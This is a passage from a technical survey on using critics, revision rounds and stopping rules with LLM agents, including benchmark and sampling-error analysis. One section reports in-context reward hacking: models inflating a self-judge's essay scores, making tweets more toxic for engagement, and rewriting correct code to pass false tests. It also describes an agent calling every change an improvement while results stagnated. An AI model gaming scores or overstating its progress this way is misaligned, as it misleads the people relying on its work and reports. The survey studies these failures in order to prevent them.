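Vasudev and colleagues' tests of the wording don't settle this. Replacing the warning with a written explanation helped Qwen-3-8B a little and harmed MiniMax-M2.1. Removing the warning raised Qwen-3-8B's success on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 52.0% and lowered GLM-4.7's from 71.0% to 68.7%, but both changes are smaller than the roughly five points the experiment could reliably detect. The template printed for the written explanations gives the predicted probability of failure and asks for a different approach, but it has no place for a description of the mistake or an alternative action.

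Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Opera*, tested much more detailed critiques on coding agents. Their critic reviews the work every five turns, or every ten on the longest tasks. It also reviews the work when the agent repeats itself, hits errors, makes no visible progress or says it has finished. The critic can let the agent continue without comment. If it objects, it has to identify one problem, cite evidence, and say what to change and how to verify the change. A second call to the critic's model, the *audit*, then rejects critiques that the evidence doesn't support. Each remaining critique stays in the agent's context until another audit confirms that the problem is solved.

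The table shows success rates for Qwen3.8-27B with the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol as its critic. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and the other two benchmarks consist of programming tasks in large code repositories.

| Benchmark | No critic | Critic without audits | Critic with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.9% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | 75.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
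| DeepSWE v1.1 | 32.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% |

A critic can therefore help an agent that already succeeds on two-thirds of its tasks. By the formula above, a gain on Terminal-Bench requires a recovery rate nearly twice the disruption rate. The simple warnings never reached that ratio on HotPotQA. The audits account for about two-thirds of the gain on Terminal-Bench and half of the gain on DeepSWE. The smaller gain on SWE-Bench Pro is less certain because results there varied by up to 3.5 points between runs.

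Better critiques could still make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have solved. Mei and colleagues found that, with the critic, the more capable agents solved more of the tasks they had never solved without it, but also failed more of the tasks they had always solved. These agents may follow advice more readily, whether or not it is sound.

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar harm from four kinds of help, including a written critique with a corrected next action. The critic could check the work in a copy of the environment and stay silent if it found nothing wrong. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, all four methods lowered the average score when help came at a random step of a successful attempt. The largest loss was 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this loss may come from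 rerunning the remaining steps, since the score of a successful attempt can only stay the same or fall.

### How SAG decides when to ask

If critiques help at some steps and do harm at others, an agent needs a rule for choosing between them. In *SAG*, a system that Park, Im and Kwon (2026) present in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, the rule depends on the actor's uncertainty about its next action:

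1. The environment lists the *admissible actions*, those that are valid at this step.
2. The actor writes its reasoning. The system then calculates how likely the actor is to write each admissible action, and converts the results into probabilities, q(a), that add up to 1.
3. From these probabilities, the system calculates two measures of uncertainty.
4. If the combined score is high enough, the critic chooses the action. Otherwise the agent takes the actor's most probable action.

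The first measure is the *normalised entropy*, H̄, which is 0 when one action has all the probability and 1 when all actions are equally likely. The second is the *margin*, *m*, between the two most probable actions, a₁ and a₂. If *n* is the number of admissible actions, then:

H̄ = −Σ q(a) log q(a) ÷ log n

m = log q(a₁) − log q(a₂)

S = H̄ + 1 if m < δ, and S = H̄ otherwise

The system calls the critic when S > τ. Park and colleagues set τ to 0.4 and δ to 0.2 on every benchmark. A narrow margin adds 1 to the score, which is enough by itself to exceed τ. The system therefore calls the critic when the top action is less than about 1.2 times as likely as the runner-up, or when the entropy exceeds 0.4.

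In one shopping task, the agent had to buy a red T-shirt for under $20 from a shop that had one at $25 and another at $18. The actor preferred the $25 shirt by a margin of only 0.04. With an entropy of 0.33, the score was 1.33, so the system called the critic, which pointed out the price limit and chose the $18 shirt.

The critic's suggestion replaces the actor's action. The actor doesn't revise the action itself, so it can't misunderstand the critique, but it also can't reject a bad suggestion. The system returns to the actor's first choice only if the suggested action isn't admissible. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) takes the opposite approach for coding agents. Its critic comments at fixed intervals and is prompted not to suggest specific commands or code changes, so the agent still has to work out what to do.

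SAG's rule requires the model's token probabilities and a finite list of actions. In WebShop, it therefore applies only to the clicks that follow the agent's initial search query, since the query could be almost any text.

### The value-of-information argument

Park and colleagues justify the rule by the *value of information*, the improvement an agent can expect from learning something before it acts. If Δ is the improvement from a critique and *c* is its cost in the same units, the agent should ask whenever E[Δ] > c. Because E[Δ] can't be calculated in practice, they approximate it:

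E[Δ] ≈ ρ × γ × Pr(error)

The agent should ask for a critique when Pr(error) > c ÷ (ργ), where ρ is the chance that the critic corrects a wrong action and γ is the average benefit of a correction.

The remaining step is to estimate the probability of error from the actor's uncertainty. If q(a) is the true probability that action *a* is correct, the top action a₁ is wrong with probability 1 − q(a₁), which must be small when entropy is low. If the correct action is also one of the top two, the probability of error is 1 ÷ (1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. At a margin of 0.2, this is 45%.

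These are strong assumptions, because a model's probability of writing an action may differ greatly from the probability that the action is correct. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their rule misses mistakes the actor makes with confidence.

The approximation also leaves out disruption. Suppose that the critic replaces a correct action with a wrong one with probability κ, and that this costs as much as a correction gains. Then:

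E[Δ] ≈ γ × [ρ × Pr(error) − κ × (1 − Pr(error))]

Even if critiques used no tokens, the agent should now ask for one only when Pr(error) > κ ÷ (ρ + κ). This has the same form as Vasudev and colleagues' threshold, but applies to a single step instead of a whole task. It also shows how a selective critic could outperform one that intervenes at every step, even before counting the tokens saved.

### How much of SAG's gain comes from the selection rule

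SAG's headline result combines several changes. Besides calling a critic selectively, the system fine-tunes the actor during the test, after every ten successes, on the actions from all successful attempts so far. Later tasks benefit from this training, and no task counts twice. To separate the effects, Park and colleagues gave two other systems the same fine-tuning. One was a plain ReAct agent. The other was *LAC*, a method from 2025 in which a language model rates the candidate actions numerically at every step. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 134 ALFWorld tasks:

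| System | Critic | Fine-tuning during the test | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | No | 24.6% | 55,000 |
| LAC | Every step | No | 61.2% | 339,000 |
| ReAct | None | Yes | 30.2% | 57,000 |
| LAC | Every step | Yes | 74.2% | 341,000 |
| SAG | Selected steps | Yes | 78.3% | 56,000 |

Of SAG's 53.7-point gain over ReAct, fine-tuning alone provides 5.6 points and adding a critic at every step provides another 44.0. In this comparison, selective critique accounts for at most the remaining 4.1 points, a difference of only five or six tasks. LAC's critic also works differently from SAG's, so even this difference may not be due to the selection rule. The reduction in token use is a clearer benefit, as SAG used 84% fewer tokens than LAC with fine-tuning. SAG's lead over LAC with fine-tuning in success rate was similar on the other two benchmarks, at 2.8 points on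 BabyAI-Text, a set of grid-world tasks, and 4.9 on WebShop.

Park and colleagues also ran SAG's own critic at every step, which is a closer test of the rule, but they report two results for ALFWorld. Success with the critic at every step was 74.8% in one table and 62.0% in another, so the rule added either 3.5 or 16.3 percentage points.

Most of the gain doesn't depend on fine-tuning. SAG reached 72.3% with the original actor and about three critic calls per task. This is surprising because the critic was the same small model with a different prompt, and models of this size have a poor record of judging their own work. The prompts may explain part of the gain. The critic is prompted to check whether the agent has the right object, has already searched a place or is repeating a failure, whereas the actor is prompted only to reason step by step and give a valid action. Adding these checks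 to the actor's own prompt might produce some of the improvement, as with the missing instruction that Huang and colleagues found in *Self-Refine*, but Park and colleagues didn't test this.

SAG's token use stayed close to ReAct's partly because its successful attempts were shorter, averaging 11.4 steps instead of 15.8. Fine-tuning also reduced calls to the critic, from 2.85 per task early in the test to 1.10 near the end. The token counts cover the actor and the critic but leave out the computation for fine-tuning. Park and colleagues don't specify whether the counts include scoring every admissible action.

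Developers can raise the threshold τ to reduce token use, but this also lowers the success rate. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.7 cut token use from 74,000 to 45,000 per task and lowered success from 79.0% to 66.1%. Success changed little below 0.4.

### Finding the steps where help pays

Park and colleagues checked their uncertainty score on 178 decisions from ten BabyAI-Text tasks. The actor disagreed with the environment's built-in planner on 17.8% of decisions in the quarter with the lowest scores and 45.5% in the quarter with the highest, so the score gives some indication of where mistakes are likely. But a critique may not be most useful where a mistake is most likely, because the agent may correct a small mistake without help or be unable to recover from a large one.

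Li, Duan and colleagues directly measured the benefit of each of their four kinds of help. They took 1,864 attempts on AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, tried each kind separately at every step except the last, and let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. On AppWorld, they then compared the results with 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty.

Together, these measures identified failing attempts moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73. They were much worse at finding the step within a failing attempt where help would be most useful. For the most effective kind of help, the best measure's ranking of the steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with their ranking by actual benefit. Locating the mistake didn't identify the best step either. In attempts that help could rescue, the first step that a judge marked as wrong was usually in the last third,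 while help was most useful in the middle. The study didn't test SAG's rule, because its 14 measures didn't include entropy over admissible actions. Its results still weaken the assumption that the risk of error is a good guide to the value of a critique.

Their alternative is to learn the value of help from the measured outcomes:

1. A small statistical model predicts the benefit of help at each step from all 14 measures and the step number.
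2. A *harm budget* limits how many successful attempts the system may disturb. Developers set the threshold so that it would have intervened in no more than, say, 10% of the successful training attempts.
3. The system intervenes at the step with the highest predicted benefit, if that exceeds the threshold. When it has to decide during the attempt, it intervenes at the first step that does.

This approach raised scores in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average. The two largest gains, 25.9 and 18.6 points, were both for Qwen3.6-35B on ALFWorld, and the other ten averaged 4.9. On AppWorld, the same agent gained only about one point, but intervening once in every attempt lowered its score by 9.9. The help in these tests was a diagnosis and suggested next actions, based partly on notes about past failures, and it worked better than the written critiques. The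 main drawback is that developers have to collect training data by rerunning the agent from every step for each new combination of benchmark, agent and kind of help.

A cheaper rule is to have a model score each step and ask for a critique only when the score is low. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, with GPT-4.1 on 165 GAIA tasks and scores from 0 to 10:

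| When the agent received a reflection | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Never | 55.76% |
| At every step | 55.15% |
| After scores below 8 | 53.33% |
| After scores below 5 | 52.12% |
| After scores below 2 | 56.36% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that knowing when to reflect matters more than reflecting at every step. Their results only weakly support this, because the best rule solved just one more task than the agent without reflection, and all five results were within seven tasks of one another. Performance also did not improve steadily as reflection became rarer.

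A score below 2 indicates serious errors, repetition or almost no progress, which a program can often detect without a model's judgement. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent for ScienceWorld that calls its critic only when it stops making progress, on the grounds that frequent calls can interrupt sound work. A separate rule-based check runs before every action and repairs or blocks invalid ones. Such triggers don't need token probabilities or thousands of reruns, but they miss an agent that progresses steadily towards the wrong goal. Mei and colleagues therefore combine them with regular reviews. They gave the same schedule to the competing critics that monitor work in progress, so their comparison doesn't show how much the triggers contribute.

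## Deciding how many rounds to run

A critic that helps in the first round may have no effect or make results worse in the third, because each successful round leaves fewer failures to fix and increases the number of successes that another revision could undo.

### A model of repeated rounds

Suppose that each round recovers the same share, *r*, of the tasks that currently fail and disrupts the same share, *d*, of those that currently succeed. If sₜ is the success rate after *t* rounds, then:

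sₜ₊₁ = (1 − d) × sₜ + r × (1 − sₜ) = r + (1 − r − d) × sₜ

The rate stops changing when recoveries and disruptions cancel out, which happens at:

s* = r ÷ (r + d)

Subtracting s* from both sides of the first equation gives the speed of approach:

sₜ − s* = (1 − r − d)ᵗ × (s₀ − s*)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − r − d. The limit s* equals 1 − p*, where p* is Vasudev and colleagues' one-round threshold.

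Their ALFWorld pilot gave r = 0.12 and d = 0.56 for an agent that succeeded on 11% of tasks by itself. If one run with the critic counts as a round, the model predicts the following success rates for that agent and for a stronger one with the same *r* and *d*:

| Rounds | Agent that starts at 11% | Agent that starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 18.7% |
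| Limit | 17.6% | 17.6% |

The weak agent makes 68% of its possible gain in the first round, because the recovery rate *r* and the disruption rate *d* add up to 0.68. The strong agent loses almost two-thirds of its successes as it approaches the same limit. That limit depends only on the ratio of *d* to *r*, so halving the disruption rate raises it as much as doubling the recovery rate, to 30% in this case.

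Real rates don't stay constant. A stronger agent would have its own *r* and *d*, and probably a lower *d*, because more of its successes would be secure. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If half of the failing tasks have a 24% chance of repair in each round and the other half have none, the recovery rate falls from 12% in the first round to about 10% in the second and 9% in the third, because repaired tasks leave the pool. Even with no disruptions, half of the original failures would never be repaired, whereas the constant-rate model predicts that the agent would eventually solve every task.

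### Near-ideal feedback

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which disruption was impossible, because the loop ended as soon as the model answered correctly. After each wrong answer, the model received feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, all the earlier tries and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback. The model then tried again, up to ten times in all. With *d* at zero, accuracy would approach 100% if the recovery rate stayed constant.

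Researchers tested five models from late 2024 and early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, on nine sets of questions. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. They compared each result with a target accuracy, the score an ideal model would get by using all the feedback. The best models ended 15 to 25 points short of the target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there is about five to seven problems.

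Better feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with the detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, the detailed feedback raised accuracy by 10.6 points, from 85.9% to 96.5%. The 85.9% is the more surprising GPQA figure because each question has four options and the model had access to its earlier answers, so it could have solved every question by the fourth try by never repeating an answer. Instead, models often repeated the same one or two options.

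To find out why questions stayed unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the failures of the two Claude versions on four of the benchmarks. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them to the model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. However, some of the feedback classified as clear and accurate could have been better. In one example, Llama 4 Scout named wheat as the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback mentioned "a specific cereal" without ruling out wheat by name, and the model chose wheat again.

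The researchers also looked for an underlying cause and found none:

- Models that were more confident in their first answers were no less likely to end up with the right one.
- Accuracy showed no consistent relation to how well known the people and things in a question were, as measured by Wikipedia page views.
- The number of reasoning steps a problem required had little to do with whether the model got stuck.
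- Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't explain it.

These are correlations, and they rule out only simple versions of each explanation. The last one suggests that passing a task to a different model after several failed rounds may be worthwhile, though the study didn't test this. Making the answers more random in each round helped very little. Generating 25 answers and discarding those the model had already given helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

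### A trained critic without the answers

Most critics don't know the correct answer, and most loops don't stop as soon as the actor is right. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured five rounds under these conditions in *ProCrit*. The task was to decide whether a social media post with an image and a caption was sarcastic. An actor wrote an analysis and a verdict, a separately trained critic commented on it, and the actor wrote a new analysis from scratch. F1 here combines the share of sarcastic posts that the actor found with the share of its "sarcastic" verdicts that were right.

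| Round | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 81.1 | 82.5% |
| 1 | 83.1 | 84.0% |
| 2 | 83.1 | 84.1% |
| 3 | 82.8 | 83.8% |
| 4 | 83.1 | 84.1% |
| 5 | 83.3 | 84.2% |

The test set has 2,409 posts, so the first round added about 36 correct verdicts, and later rounds moved the total up and down by about ten. Xu and colleagues therefore use a single round.

Constant rates could produce this pattern only if the first round corrected about 80% of the wrong verdicts and reversed about 15% of the right ones. That many changes for a gain of 1.5 points seems unlikely. More likely, the critic changed the verdicts it could in the first round and had little new to add afterwards. The actor's training may also have contributed, since it was trained to revise first drafts but not revisions.

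Even the first round isn't always worth running. On Reddit posts, which neither model had trained on, one round lowered F1 from 84.8 to 83.7 because the actor found more of the sarcastic posts but also mislabelled more sincere ones. When the actor revised its drafts without a critic, F1 on the main test set fell from 81.1 to 75.9.

### The plateau in long agent tasks

An agent's history also grows as it keeps working, and a longer history can itself interfere with the work. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) studied this with General AgentBench, a collection of 496 search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. The agent always has access to the tools for every kind of task. Whenever the agent tried to finish, the system prompted it to continue until its history reached a set number of tokens. The researchers reran each task from the start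 with increasingly large token limits.

They define the *scaling plateau* as the budget beyond which extra context no longer brings a statistically reliable gain. For each step from one budget to the next, they calculate a cautious estimate of the gain:

C = average gain per task − z × standard error

Here z is 1.645 for 95% confidence in a single comparison, and the standard error includes a correction for the share of the benchmark sampled. The plateau is the budget reached by the last step where C is above zero. If there is no such step, the plateau is the smallest budget.

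For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, C was positive for each step from 64,000 tokens to 80,000, 96,000 and then 112,000, but it was −0.045 for the step to 128,000, so the plateau was at 112,000. The negative value means that the data couldn't confirm a further gain, not that accuracy necessarily fell. The plateau is defined by the last reliable gain, so it can come after a dip from which the agent later recovered.

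Across five models and the four kinds of task, most agents improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, at points that depended on both the model and the task. Some fluctuated or declined from the start. Individual tasks switched between solved and unsolved as the budget grew. Li, Ming and colleagues attribute this partly to the long history, which disrupted reasoning that had been correct, and partly to chance, because each budget was tested with a fresh attempt.

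Telling an agent to continue is a crude method, so the study compared it with two others on coding and tool-use tasks, using Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, the agent summarised its progress before each turn, and in the other, GPT-5 checked the work and the agent revised it. GPT-5's guidance raised scores at a given budget, most clearly on coding, but under all three methods scores eventually levelled off or declined as the budget grew. The test was harsh because the agents weren't allowed to stop when they had finished. It also measured the budget in tokens of context rather than rounds of critique.

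### When revision serves the critic

Scores can also stop rising because the actor is improving the wrong thing. *Reward hacking* means pursuing a measured score at the expense of the goal it stands for. It usually arises in training, but a revision loop can produce it without changing the model's weights, which researchers call *in-context reward hacking*.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model acted as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. Human readers graded the same essays by the same criteria, without seeing the earlier versions. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the humans', which stalled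 and finally fell.

A copy of the same model that saw each essay in isolation gave scores close to the human ones, so the judge's general taste wasn't the cause. The gap was largest when author and judge could see the same earlier rounds, and it was no longer statistically significant when one of them saw more rounds than the other. GPT-4 showed the problem less. A simple precaution is to have a critic with no access to the earlier rounds make the final assessment. Pan and colleagues also describe a related experiment from the same year, in which a model that rewrote tweets to attract more engagement made them more toxic. The score in that experiment measured engagement correctly but left out toxicity.

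Feedback from tests can have the same effect when the tests are wrong. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that no correct program could pass them all. At every turn, the model saw one failed test and could rewrite its program. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate over eight turns, and for most the biggest drop came in the first round of revision. The models seldom hard-coded the expected output. More often, they concluded that they had misunderstood the problem and changed a correct program to solve a different one.

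Training can make a model more resistant to false feedback. One version of Qwen3-8B fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over the eight turns, while a version trained on examples with false test results rose by 2.8 points to 50.5%. The second version did slightly worse on an ordinary benchmark, perhaps because it had become too reluctant to accept valid feedback.

### From early purchases to endless searching

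A critic can also discourage a mistake so effectively that the agent stops making progress. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had small models label their own progress as positive, neutral or negative before every action and give a short reason. The models then chose their next action with this judgement in view.

On WebShop, the untrained models often bought a product without selecting any of the required options. This happened in 69.1% of failed attempts without the judgements and 21.6% with them. However, the share of failed attempts in which the agent issued the same search at least three times rose from 17.5% to 67.8% with the judgements. The negative judgements made the agent less likely to buy, but it could not evaluate products, so it kept searching until it had used all 15 steps.

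Overall success still rose a little, from 11.3% to 17.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Counting only premature purchases would have made the improvement look much larger. The format required a label and a reason but not a better action, so the agent had nothing to try in place of the purchase.

### Four stopping rules

The simplest rule is to run a fixed number of rounds. This makes the amount of compute predictable and needs no judgement about when to stop, but it treats every task alike. An agent that was right the first time may spoil its answer in the remaining rounds, and one that is close to a solution may run out of rounds. If nothing reliable checks the result, one round is a sensible default, because later rounds added little in *ProCrit*. With a reliable check, the early gains in *Feedback Friction* suggest allowing three or four.

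A second rule is to stop when the critic approves. The critic may approve too easily, and Reflexion's self-check never triggered in one equal-budget test. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a small pilot in which an agent repeatedly edited a website to win more sign-ups from simulated users. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. A stronger model that read the full text and every change did better, but not by enough: 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

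The judge's task was difficult because sign-ups followed a hidden formula based on features such as page size and the number of steps. The same judge accepted no false improvements on a task where the text itself showed whether the agent had succeeded. Approval is therefore a reasonable rule only when the critic can see the evidence of success, which it can't if, for example, a bug appears only when the program runs.

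An external test doesn't rely on the critic's opinion. In Park and Choi's pilot, a system kept only changes that increased actual sign-ups. It averaged 110 sign-ups when the agent learned only whether each change had passed, and 113 when the agent also saw the numbers, so most of the benefit evidently came from rejecting bad changes. But a test can be wrong, as in *COBALT*, or incomplete. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes earlier experiments in which agents repeatedly optimised code against an easily computed measure of quality. In 73.8% of the optimisations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the measure improved but performance on the real task did not.

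The last rule is to stop when a round leaves the action unchanged. For an agent, the comparison should cover only the action, since a model can write new reasoning and then click the same button. This rule needs no extra computation, but it would also stop a model that repeated the wrong answer "wheat". It also fails to stop a model that keeps switching between actions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 often changed its program to satisfy a false test and changed it back when a correct test appeared in the next round. The loop needs a maximum number of rounds in any case, and it should also stop if an earlier action returns.

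None of these rules determines which version to keep, and the last version isn't necessarily the best. *ReLook* (2025), which trains models to write web pages with a visual critic, found that a revision could score lower than the draft before it even when the critic's suggestions were good. During training, it accepts a revision only if it scores higher than every earlier version. After ten failed tries in a round, it stops and keeps the best version so far. An earlier design penalised the model for revisions that scored lower, and the model learned to revise less often. Keeping the highest-scoring version guards against worse revisions only to the extent that the score is reliable. If the score no longer measures success at the task, the rule will keep the version that most exploits the score.

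Developers can set the maximum number of rounds by running a pilot, saving the result of every round, and counting the recoveries and disruptions in each. A pilot of 50 tasks will rarely contain enough of either after the first round to justify a second.

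## Choosing a benchmark and reading its scores

Both the number and the choice of tasks limit what a pilot can show. Most experiments on critiques use a few public benchmarks, which differ in the mistakes an agent can make and in whether a critic could catch them.

### What the agent has to do

| Benchmark | Task | Typical length | Actions | Valid actions listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Find and buy a product that fits a request | 6–8 actions | Search queries and clicks | Clicks only |
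| ALFWorld | Household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table | 12–16 actions | Short commands, such as "take" or "heat" | In most setups |
| ScienceWorld | Elementary science experiments of 30 types | About 11 actions | More than 20 kinds of command, combined with objects and places | Kinds of command only |
| TextCraft | Craft a Minecraft item from given recipes | About 6 actions | Get, craft, check the inventory | Recipes only |
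| BabyAI-Text | Follow an instruction in a grid world | 7–15 actions | Turn, move, pick up, drop | Yes |
| τ-bench and τ²-bench | Serve a simulated customer under company rules | Up to 40 turns | Messages and tool calls | Tools, but not what to enter in them |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete a job on the command line | Often dozens of commands | Any shell command | No |

The lengths for WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI-Text are averages for successful single-pass attempts by the four models that Park and colleagues tested. Those for ScienceWorld and TextCraft come from Yang and colleagues' training data, where successful attempts average about 11 critiqued actions in ScienceWorld and 6 in TextCraft. Failed attempts often run to the step limit.

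A critic has few invalid commands to catch when the environment lists every valid action. Invalid commands are more likely in ScienceWorld, because the prompt gives only templates such as "pour OBJ into OBJ" and the agent has to name the objects.

| Benchmark | Can it restart? | Scoring | Critiques it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Yes, and repeating the same actions leads to the same page | Partial reward, or the share of purchases with full reward | Better search queries; checks before a purchase |
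| ALFWorld | Yes | Goal reached or not | Warnings about the order of steps; reflections between attempts |
| ScienceWorld | Yes | Points for partial progress, up to 100 | Advice during long procedures |
| TextCraft | Yes | Item crafted or not | Checks of a plan against the recipes |
| BabyAI-Text | Yes, and repeating the same actions has the same effect | Goal reached or not | Advice to an agent that is stuck, compared with a built-in planner |
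| τ-bench and τ²-bench | Yes, but the simulated customer may reply differently | Final state of the database, plus any information the customer needed | Checks against the rules before a change to the database |
| Terminal-Bench | Yes, in a fresh copy of the system | Automated tests of the result | Critiques based on program output |

ALFWorld is particularly useful for testing whether a critic notices steps in the wrong order. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that choose directly from the list of valid actions. One of them, JEV, completed 70.8% of the tasks that involve placing two objects in either order, but only 14.7% of those that involve cleaning, heating or cooling an object before placing it. JEV often put the object down too early, even though it could identify the right step. When the researchers removed the placement from the goal, the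 probability JEV gave to the required step rose from 14.6% to 77.6%.

A critic can make the same mistake. In one attempt, an agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, then took it out and heated it. When JEV judged each action from the history up to that point, it scored the early placement 0.79 and the later trip to the microwave 0.23. When it judged them with the whole attempt in view, it scored them 0.60 and 0.50. ALFWorld can therefore show how much a critic gains from seeing what happened after an action, information that is unavailable to a critic that works before the action.

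### Why scores don't transfer between papers

WebShop's average score and success rate can differ widely. Yao and colleagues found that expert human shoppers had an average score of 82.1 out of 100 but fully satisfied only 59.6% of requests. A program that searched for the exact text of the request and bought the first result scored 45.6, with 9.6% success. The two measures can also rank methods differently. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of a small model. One scored 77.2 with 67.7% success, and the other scored 78.6 with 66.6% success.

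The size of the shop and the number of actions allowed also vary between studies. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 products instead of 1.18 million, which leaves far fewer wrong products to choose from, and allowed 30 actions. Liu and colleagues allowed 15. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 33.5% of requests in Park and colleagues' tests, while the open model Gemma 4 31B succeeded on 53.1% in Zeng and colleagues' tests. Those figures are weak evidence of which model is better at shopping.

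In their main results on ALFWorld, Park and colleagues report a single-pass baseline of 24.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Vasudev and colleagues report 5.8% for the newer Qwen-3-8B. The two groups also used different agent software and different numbers of tasks, 134 and 202.

The step limit probably explains part of the gap. Vasudev and colleagues stopped every attempt after 15 actions, but the successful attempts in Park and colleagues' baseline took 15.8 actions on average, so a limit of 15 would have cut many of them short. Liu and colleagues show how much a limit can matter. Their best 1.5-billion-parameter model had completed the following shares of ALFWorld tasks after each number of actions:

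| Actions taken | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 47.4% |
| 15 | 65.7% |
| 20 | 74.5% |
| 30 | 82.9% |

An agent told it had only 15 actions might use fewer actions to finish a task, so 65.7% is only a rough estimate of its score under that limit.

The answer format alone can change a score by as much as a good critic might. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B on 134 ALFWorld tasks with its reasoning switched off. It completed 38.8% when it wrote its choice and the probabilities as structured text, and 58.2% when they read its choice from the probabilities of the first token. On another set of 140 tasks, it did better with structured text, completing 49.3% compared with 45.0%. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, completed 34.3% of one set and 55.2% of the other. GPT-4.1, an older model, reached 80.6% in Park and colleagues' tests, where it could reason before each action.

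In τ-bench and its successors, the score also depends on the model that simulates the customer. Zeng and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B both to simulate the customer and to judge whether the agent had given the required information. A more patient or talkative simulated customer could change the scores even if the agent stayed the same.

The number of attempts can differ within a single table. Park and colleagues report pass@3 for Reflexion and pass@1 for everything else. The safest comparison is therefore between a critic and a single-pass baseline that the same researchers ran on the same tasks, with the same prompt, limits and number of attempts.

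### How large the sampling error is

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks an agent might face, so its score would change with a different sample. If *s* is the success rate and *n* the number of tasks, each attempted once, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

For Park and colleagues' 78.3% on 134 ALFWorld tasks, this is 1.96 × √(0.783 × 0.217 ÷ 134), or about 7 points either way. Other sample sizes give:

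| Tasks | Margin at 50% success | Margin at 78% success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±17.9 points | ±14.8 points |
| 60 | ±12.7 points | ±10.5 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±8.1 points |
| 134 | ±8.5 points | ±7.0 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±5.7 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

These margins apply to a single score. When two methods run on the same tasks, the error in the difference between them depends on how many outcomes change. If the critic produces R recoveries and D disruptions, then:

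margin of the difference = 1.96 × √(R + D − (R − D)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Suppose a critic raises the number of solved tasks by eight out of 134, or 6.0 points. If it recovers eight tasks that had failed and disrupts none that had succeeded, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the gain is probably real. If it recovers 20 and disrupts 12, the margin is 8.2 points, and the same gain could easily be due to chance. Researchers should therefore publish the counts of recoveries and disruptions as well as the two success rates.

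Repeating each task reduces the margin of error, but by less than running the same number of attempts on new tasks would. Zeng and colleagues ran 16 attempts at each of 60 τ²-bench tasks. If all 960 attempts were independent samples, the margin at 60% success would be about 3 points. But some tasks are harder than others, and the sample still contains only 60 tasks. If differences between tasks account for half of the variation in outcomes, the margin is about 9 points, compared with 12.4 for one attempt per task. Repeated attempts are more useful for comparing two methods on the same tasks, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out.

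For the same reason, close agreement between runs can be misleading. When Park and colleagues changed the order of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, their system scored between 78.2% and 78.7%, so the order mattered little. The score on a new set of tasks could still differ by several points.

Scores on small benchmarks can also vary greatly between runs. One of Vasudev and colleagues' critic setups gave MiniMax-M2.1 success rates of 26.7%, 3.3% and 6.7% in three runs of the same 30 GAIA tasks. They calculate that their experiments could reliably detect changes of about 12 points or more on GAIA and 4 points or more on ALFWorld, where they ran 202 tasks three times. They therefore treat their best ALFWorld gain, 2.8 points, as evidence of the effect's direction but not its size.

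### A baseline that is too low

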